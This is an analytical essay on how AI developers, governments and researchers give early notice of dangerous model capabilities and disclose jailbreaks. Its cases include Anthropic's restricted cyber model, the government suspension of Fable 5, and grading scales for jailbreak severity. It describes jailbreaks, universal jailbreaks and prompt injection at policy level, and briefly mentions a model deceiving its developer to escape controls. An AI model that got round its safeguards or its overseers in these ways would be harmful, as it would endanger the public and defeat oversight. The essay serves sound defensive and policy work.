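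Like an embargo, the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Four to seven months is close to the seven that vendors had for Spectre. But a secret flaw may well stay undiscovered for that long, whereas rival AI companies are all trying to build more capable models. A developer that withdraws a model should therefore expect an equally capable one to appear and plan for that date.

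## Giving defenders and governments early notice of an AI capability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and building working attacks on them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to only about 50 organisations, which were to use the model to repair important software before Anthropic's rivals developed similar models.

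The Spectre embargo had kept the flaw itself secret, whereas Anthropic publicly disclosed the capability but restricted who could use it. The repairs were made to other people's software and left the model as capable as before.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

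Anthropic worried even more about what the model could do with a flaw after finding it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that the model could turn flaws into the components of an attack and join these into a complete one. They give this ability as a primary reason for the restricted release.

At launch, over 99 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Selling the model to everyone would have let attackers find the same flaws before they were fixed. Anthropic also had no safeguard it trusted to stop attackers without obstructing defenders, who make much the same requests.

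Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's best evidence that Mythos is better comes from Mozilla, which found more than ten times as many flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But the comparison was not controlled, since the code had changed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

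Outsiders have confirmed more of the claim about building attacks than of the one about finding flaws. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic concedes that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. So Schneier could be right about finding flaws, and Anthropic could still have had good reason for caution.

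He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it, much as Kaminsky had in 2008. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing a cryptographic hash for many of the secret flaws. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing the document changes the code. When Anthropic later publishes a flaw, anyone can check that its description hasn't changed since April. This guards against invented discoveries, but outsiders can't use the hashes to judge how serious the flaws are in the meantime.

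### What the defenders repaired

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150. Firefox is close to an ideal case because Mozilla owns the code, can write the fix itself and can send it to users automatically.

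Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was much harder to repair. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results as of 22 May.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

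Maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the flaws Anthropic reported, some of which it had sent unchecked at the maintainers' request. Schneier found the low rate suspicious, but Anthropic's explanations are plausible. Many reports were recent, and some projects patch flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly with poor AI-written reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

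Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it is too low, because it leaves out slower repairs that are still under way. Anthropic also reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Some of these flaws may have been minor, but the customers were repairing their own code and did not have to persuade a volunteer to do it. For much of the software that everyone shares, finding flaws faster was no longer the main need.

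### How well Glasswing met the conditions for an embargo

An embargo without a complete fix is worthwhile if defenders can use the time, attackers don't catch up, the right people can take part and something will end the restriction. Glasswing clearly gave defenders time they could use. One advantage it had over the embargoes on Spectre and Phoenix was that many repairs were complete fixes, which no model can bypass.

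After defenders fix the flaws that one model can find, the next model can find more. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that version 5.1 scored 78.3 per cent on a test of rediscovering known flaws and version 5.2 scored 89.6 per cent. Programmers also keep writing new code with new mistakes. Defenders therefore have to repeat the search with each stronger model, preferably before attackers get a similar one.

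Attackers learned from the announcement that the capability existed, so the second condition depended on keeping them from using it. They might steal the model, get past a partner's controls or obtain a rival model. OpenAI had a rival model, GPT-5.5, the same month, but also controlled access to it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

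Open-weight models matter most here. If they lag by the four to seven months that AISI estimates, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, counting from 7 April. It could take longer because the jump was so large, but a careful defender would have planned for August.

In May, Anthropic was also keeping secret 827 confirmed software flaws that it estimated to be serious and had not yet reported to maintainers. Anyone with a similar model might find some of them first, and a thief who gained access to Anthropic's records could find them all.

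The group given early access was too small at first. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

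Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools, so 200 partners were a small start. Most organisations can wait. A hospital that uses Firefox, for example, needs Mozilla's update more than it needs Mythos. A hospital that runs its own old software is worse off, because that software may never be examined by anyone in the programme.

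Setting an end date was Glasswing's weakest point. Anthropic planned a general release once it had safeguards that were both strong and precise. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have them and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block or limit dangerous work. Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged that these safeguards might also block legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The company had apparently accepted less precise safeguards to release the model sooner.

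Ordinary customers therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this kind. The unrestricted version is still available only to vetted users. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a programme in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. An embargo meant to give defenders a head start has become a lasting vetting system, which may be the only sensible outcome when the capability is permanent.

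### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and *Path to Astra* explains the decision. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to selected organisations and then to ordinary paying customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

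In April Anthropic had withheld the whole model from the public, whereas OpenAI withheld one kind of use. OpenAI's approach lets people write documents or do research with the model immediately, but it puts the dangerous capability behind filters that a very large number of strangers can test, so one good jailbreak could undo the restriction. Anthropic accepted the same risk when it released Fable 5. Glasswing's first partners could also misuse the model or lose control of their accounts, but Anthropic had only about 50 of them to watch.

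The 27 days between OpenAI's warning and the first release were enough for a company to install existing patches, but barely enough for maintainers to write new ones, given Anthropic's average of two weeks for each serious flaw. Astra's announcement probably did less than Glasswing to help defenders prepare, because software makers had known since April that such models were coming. That also made a short warning easier to justify in September than it would have been in spring.

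### What defenders could do with notice of a biological capability

Software makers can fix a flaw and send every user the corrected version, but nobody can do this for the human body's vulnerability to a virus. Defenders and governments given early notice of a model that could help make biological weapons would therefore have to respond in other ways.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic now offers the model's biological functions to vetted life scientists. This is useful for medical research, but it is a poor equivalent of Glasswing because most of these scientists are not repairing anything an attacker would target.

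Companies that make DNA to order are among the defenders who could use a warning fastest. Many compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A model might help someone design a harmful protein whose sequence looks unfamiliar. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, therefore suggest that researchers and DNA companies develop screening that does not rely on similarity alone. (This O'Brien is not the one who tested data filtering.)

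A Microsoft-led team has already tried something close to this. In a paper in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that some screening programs missed them. Before publishing, they privately told the programs' makers and helped them prepare updates. The updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The team also restricted access to its most sensitive data.

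This was coordinated disclosure of a flaw in the defences around AI tools. The update mitigated the flaw, but some sequences still got through and the design tools did not change. As with SS7, protection also depends on every company taking part, because a criminal can order from one that does not screen. A government that received a private warning could press those companies to start screening.

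Medical countermeasures take much longer. Even the first covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. Their makers also knew which virus they were fighting. If they learned only that a model can help design pathogens, they wouldn't know which pathogen an attacker would choose.

Governments can make some preparations without knowing the pathogen, such as stockpiling masks, improving ventilation in public buildings, testing sewage for signs of an outbreak and paying for drugs that work against whole families of viruses. These measures need budgets and years of work, so a month of private notice would only be enough to start them. A developer that finds a serious biological capability should therefore expect to keep the restrictions in place much longer than it would for a cyber capability. Publishing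 the weights would be especially dangerous because it would permanently end the protection those restrictions provide.

Developers also need to be more careful about what the warning contains than they would be with a software flaw. Vendors could use a detailed report to reproduce a software flaw and then remove it, but a detailed demonstration of a biological capability could stay useful to an attacker for decades. A DNA company needs test cases for its screening program, and a health ministry mainly needs to know how large the risk is and how soon others might have the same capability. Neither needs a complete weapon design, and the developer should not produce one to prove the capability exists.

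### A route from finder to defender

O'Brien and colleagues adapted coordinated disclosure to what they call dual-use capabilities, which can be used for defence or to cause serious harm. They interviewed 66 experts and then proposed a route for reporting these capabilities in the United States.

1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be the developer, a testing organisation it has hired, an independent researcher or a government institute.
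2. The finder sends the evidence to the model's developer and to a coordinator, preferably a government office with legal protection for people who report.
3. The coordinator ranks reports by urgency and passes the important ones to the agency responsible for that type of risk.
4. The agency checks the evidence and estimates the possible harm. In serious cases, a working group brings in other defenders.
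5. The defenders act before the details become public. The developer can restrict the model, cloud companies can refuse to run it, and others can repair software or improve DNA screening.

The proposal limits information to a small group at first to give defenders as much time as possible. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Anthropic had publicly announced Mythos Preview's capability, so the defenders' head start depended entirely on restricting access to the model.

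In one invented scenario, a developer discovers halfway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the finding and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

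This scenario described something very close to Glasswing two years in advance, but its timeline was optimistic. Mythos Preview had a rival within weeks, though it came from OpenAI rather than a hostile country. The scenario also has the agencies patching major flaws within the year, but in practice open-source maintainers fell behind almost immediately. A more realistic plan would include money and engineers for the people who write the patches.

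O'Brien and colleagues also found several reasons why a finder might stay silent. Companies feared that a government office would leak their trade secrets. A researcher might break secrecy laws by showing that a model could work out classified nuclear information. Some employees had signed non-disclosure agreements, and people outside the companies had no obvious office to contact.

### Which parts now exist in the United States

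The 2024 proposal built on an order by President Biden that made developers of the most powerful models report some test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created two separate arrangements in June 2026.

One is Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the government launched on 14 July. It collects reports that people have produced with AI, removes duplicates and checks the rest. Suitable cases then go to VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC already uses to coordinate disclosure, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains. CISA intends the clearinghouse to supplement existing disclosure work, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

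The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered such promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be valuable because Glasswing produced far more reports than maintainers could handle. Maintainers would still have to write the patches, though, and their backlog could grow if reports arrived faster.

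The Gold Eagle clearinghouse resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but it handles reports of software flaws. Someone who uses an AI model to find a flaw in Linux can submit that flaw, but the clearinghouse has no stated role in handling reports that a model can build attacks. It also has no stated role in biology.

The order's other arrangement does cover capabilities, but only in cybersecurity. The National Security Agency (NSA), with advice from other agencies, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The government and the developer can also choose those partners together.

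The 30 days therefore give the government early notice, while Mozilla or a water company might hear nothing until the period ends. The wait may be worthwhile if officials use it to test the model and draw up a good list of partners, but it delays repairs by a month if they only confirm what the developer already knows.

### What the law requires before any harm

A developer may have to tell a government something about a capability even if nobody has misused it, but the duties vary widely.

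| Rule | Before any harm | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a summary of the risk assessment with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission within two weeks that a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", then assess and reduce the risks | Report serious incidents without undue delay |

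These Californian duties apply to the largest developers before any harm occurs. They cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with a weapon or cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Discovering such a capability in a test does not by itself count as a "critical safety incident", so the 15-day reporting deadline does not apply. Most of the listed incidents involve actual injury or damage, but one exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

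By default, a developer sends California a summary of internal risks every three months. If it discovers a capability just after sending one, the state may not learn of it for almost three months, and a rival could release a comparable model in that time. The law does protect some employees who report a serious danger, which partly addresses the silence that O'Brien and colleagues described.

The European rules require developers to contact regulators earlier. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so the duty to notify usually depends on the amount of computing used and can arise before anyone has tested for a particular capability. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the EU AI Office a report on cyber, biological and other risks by the time they put a model on the market. But a capability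 found later does not count as a "serious incident" until it has contributed to serious harm.

Neither law guarantees that a warning reaches the people who could act on it. California's emergency office or the European Commission may learn about a capability without having to tell a software maintainer or a DNA company. The US order includes a step for choosing defenders, but developers are free to ignore it.

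### Objections to early notice

Critics can fairly complain that early notice favours large companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined Glasswing at the start, and they compete with smaller firms that did not get the model. Security companies in the programme could improve the products they sell. Axios reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get access. Companies without contacts there presumably had less success.

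Choosing large vendors made sense because a few large patches protect a great many users, as Vixie also pointed out in 2008. The distribution of money is harder to defend. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source groups, even though the shortage was of people to check and patch flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later fund that concentrates on patching and more secure design, but the fund's $35 million also consists of credits. Paying maintainers directly would have helped more. Published admission rules, with a right to appeal, would also make it harder to favour business partners.

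Another danger is that a developer could show its model to the government, wait 30 days and then present the lack of an objection as approval to release it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that customers will not know which tests officials ran or what counted as a pass. When it releases the model, the developer should state what work defenders have finished and what remains, because the waiting period alone does not show that they have done any.

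Companies have the opposite worry, that they will need permission no law requires. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but the White House still asked OpenAI to limit a release in the summer and used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 for a time. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that many in the industry have called for more consistent rules. A company that expects a warning to bring an unpredictable ban has a reason to test less thoroughly or report later. Clear public criteria would reduce that incentive, even if the tests stayed secret.

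Notice given to a government can also go unpublished, as CISA's report on telephone networks did for four years. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and the administration had not published its framework for testing models by mid-August. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked how officials would classify models and whether independent experts would take part. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with any secret material in an annex. This is sensible because officials can explain who makes the decisions without publishing a list of attack tests that could help criminals.

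The NSA's role adds a conflict of interest, since the agency also breaks into foreign computer systems. For up to 30 days, it could have access to a model that finds unknown flaws while the makers of the affected software do not. The order calls for limits on how the government may use these models but does not specify them. Developers could insist that, during the test, officials report every flaw they find to the affected vendor.

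Companies also have reason to be careful about what they submit. When Gold Eagle opened, the government had not explained how it would keep reports confidential. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits and public-records requests when they share information about cyber threats, but it was then due to expire on 30 September 2026. K&L Gates warned that the law might not cover reports sent through a university's system.

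The government's framework reportedly also leaves out open models. That exempts the developers whose mistakes are hardest to reverse and who would benefit most from a month of testing before release. The assessment of Kimi K3 showed that such models can be tested early. Under a new rule, the government could ask developers to allow this testing before they publish weights, and to give software makers and DNA companies time to respond to the results.

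## Reporting ways round a model's safeguards when the capability remains

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way round its safeguards.

A jailbreak report shows a developer that a safeguard has failed to contain a capability the developer usually knew about, much as TRRespass and Phoenix showed that mitigations for Rowhammer had failed. Repairing the safeguard leaves the capability in the model, so somebody else can look for another way to reach it.

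Unlike a memory maker, the developer of a hosted model can respond within days, usually by retraining a filter. People disagree about how much such a repair achieves, and so about whether someone who finds a way round the safeguards should keep it private until the repair is made.

### Is there a fix to wait for?

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They want coordinated disclosure with a limited embargo. Both have experience reporting jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

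Google does not think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it. Even if Google is right that repairs take a long time, that is a reason to collect good reports early.

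A 2025 blog post, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, goes further and says that prompt injection has no fix. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent works for the attacker. The post argues that blocking one prompt does little because someone will find another, often on the same day. It calls successful prompts "demonstrations" of a risk the vendor chose to accept, and recommends sharing them quickly, as security teams share information about new malware. It would reserve private reports for mistakes in an agent's design.

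These disagreements are partly about what counts as a fix. A developer can block one prompt almost immediately, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But nobody can yet block every jailbreak. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. The researchers only had to combine simple public techniques. A developer that fixed one of these jailbreaks would still have many left.

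Better safeguards make an attacker's work harder. In July 2026, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared four models under the same conditions. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The result applies only to the attacks they tried. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

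Test results from the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* show how much a partial repair can help. In November 2026, an attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 per cent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7 per cent chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon. Attackers may need fewer in practice because they learn from their failures. But extra attempts also give the defender more time to notice, as with random ports in DNS, and a developer can ban an account after the first few.

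A repair that only makes a jailbreak harder is therefore worth a short wait. A long wait is riskier because other people are also looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

The blog post's case for rapid publication applies better to prompt injection than to jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons. A company that learns its AI assistant can be hijacked can stop giving it access to email, but the possible victims of a chemical attack cannot protect themselves by reading the prompt that helped the attacker. They have a strong interest in knowing that a safeguard failed, but publishing the exact method would mainly help other attackers.

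### Giving notice only when a fix is feasible

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to separate flaws that need private notice from those that don't. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, defines a security vulnerability as behaviour that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to cause harm, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce normally tells the developer about such a flaw first and publishes within 60 days, though it can agree to wait longer if the developer is making a genuine effort.

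The policy's second category, behavioural flaws, covers most other problems, including flattery, manipulation and harmful responses to people in mental distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether the developer could and probably would fix the problem in time, and whether secrecy would make the public safer. If a chatbot flatters its users and nobody knows how to stop it, early publication can help people choose a better product without giving attackers anything useful.

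This distinction is harder to apply to a jailbreak that a developer can only make less reliable. Suppose a prompt obtains dangerous biological advice in 60 of 100 attempts, and the best available filter would reduce that to two. The flaw would still exist, so on a strict reading the flaw would not meet the third condition and the developer would not be entitled to advance notice. But Transluce also lists universal jailbreaks and serious failures of biological safeguards as security vulnerabilities.

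The two parts of the policy are consistent only if "fix" includes mitigation. That is the better reading, because cutting successful attempts from 60 to two is worth a short delay. Transluce could make this clearer by asking whether the developer can substantially reduce the harm during the notice period, even if it cannot remove the flaw.

If the same jailbreak works on an open-weight model, private copies will stay vulnerable. Transluce can then use an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good. The exception specifically mentions open-weight models. Transluce could tell the public that the safeguards had failed and withhold the prompt indefinitely. Because different people can use the information in each case, the lack of a fix is a reason to publish the chatbot's flattery sooner but never to publish the biological jailbreak in full.

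### How one jailbreak report took Fable 5 offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, share the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company had warned that people would probably find narrower ones.

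Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it, and the government learned of their report. In the Fortune article *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) notes that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first told Anthropic.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic says that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

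Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all releases of leading models. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process with clear rules.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and once worked on security at Microsoft, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders, as Kahn reports. To repair faulty code, a model must first find the fault, which is also what an attacker needs.

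On 14 June, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risks. They argued that models like Fable were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order took useful tools away from defenders. More than 120 people eventually signed, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

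The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick publicly confirmed the change.

### What the repair left in place

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the repair that ended the standoff as a single filter tuned to one technique.

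Moussouris was therefore wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the method, but she was right about the drawback. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The underlying model can still find flaws, and Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

The filter may also have removed little danger, because an attacker who wanted only to find software flaws like those in Amazon's report could have used another model. When Fable blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable had. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find them too.

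On 12 June, Anthropic said a demonstration of the jailbreak had found a few minor flaws, all previously known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This was more serious, though Anthropic says every other model it tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but the signatories of the open letter agreed that other models could do similar work, which gives the claim some outside support.

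### Which parts of the story rest on unnamed sources

The order is well established. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic published its own account of the suspension and the repair, and Lutnick confirmed the return. The government's internal decisions before the letter are much less certain.

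Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* bases its account of 12 June on people familiar with the matter. They say Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the jailbreak, and that President Trump approved the ban on foreign users. A source close to Anthropic says officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model and did not explain the risk. Some officials were frustrated that they could not immediately reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but that source says he was on the phone within an hour.

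The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* summarises an Axios report in which unnamed officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable without waiting for a clearinghouse that the president's June order had called for. Compliance with that order was voluntary. One official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen, but the company had said so publicly at the launch.

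Another unnamed source suggested to Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by choosing Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a political opponent. If so, the restriction was not based only on the technical evidence, but this claim comes from one anonymous account of other people's motives.

Officials had some reason to act quickly, because on the first day they could not know whether the reported method was an isolated trick or the start of something broader. But CAISI could test the safeguards, and a few days of joint testing would probably have shown how the jailbreak compared with what other models could do. Most of that work happened only after defenders had lost access.

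### Grading a jailbreak's severity

During the dispute, companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale combines four measures.

| Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|
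| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes even experts well beyond their existing tools |
| Breadth | The same method works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the method into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The method is public or easy to find |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer cannot mitigate the jailbreak soon, which makes the finding more urgent.

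If Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, Amazon's jailbreak gave little or no capability gain and would score at or near the bottom of the scale. That would support Anthropic's complaint about the suspension. But Anthropic led the work on the scale after the dispute, so others should test the scale before a government relies on it.

The score also depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe. Today it would score zero because every security scanner can detect the flaw. The score is useful for deciding how urgently to repair one model's safeguards, but it does not measure the total danger. If several open-weight models become able to do what a jailbroken model can, the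 jailbreak's score falls while hospitals and banks face more possible attackers.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its own framework for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The framework uses four similar factors, which Business Standard lists as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December.

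A shared scale would make it harder for one company to dismiss a jailbreak that another considers critical, but companies could still score their own models leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting finders appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with senior managers' approval, and it would publish how many times it did so. An outside expert would be especially useful for judging capability gain, which requires comparing the jailbroken model with its rivals.

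### Contracts that forbid disclosure after a repair

When Fable returned, Anthropic also set up a more open way to report cyber jailbreaks of the model, through a programme on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive security reports. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay for reports.

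Anthropic and OpenAI both run bug bounties that pay people for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's contract forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic sets rewards at its discretion, using internal grading rules.

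Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened its cyber programme because the suspension had put it under pressure. Another possible reason is that details about biological weapons stay dangerous much longer than those of most software flaws. This is a good reason to keep prompts and dangerous answers secret after a repair, particularly as a small change might make an old jailbreak work again. It does not justify stopping a researcher from saying that a safeguard failed and that the company took three months to respond.

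Barton-Cooper and Gleave want contracts to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but to let researchers give a general account once the company has made a repair or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and any other company whose models have the same weakness. Present contracts do not clearly permit researchers to tell other companies, although many jailbreaks work on more than one model. A researcher who obeys the contract may therefore help one company repair its safeguards but leave its rivals' users exposed.

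Even the more open arrangement needs a time limit. In its disclosure policy on HackerOne, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Without a deadline like Project Zero's 90 days, a company that wanted to avoid embarrassment could delay its answer. The limit could usually be shorter for a hosted model, since Anthropic built and tested its new filter for Fable in less than three weeks.

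Researchers who find jailbreaks in other companies' models may have nowhere suitable to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on making a chemical weapon, and he received only an automatic reply.

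Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages some companies from responding. A written report could later help a victim prove that the company knew of a danger. This is plausible, but they do not show that it is why any particular company stayed silent. An overworked safety team might also miss an email. A frustrated finder who gets no reply may post the jailbreak online, as many already do.

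### One place to report a jailbreak

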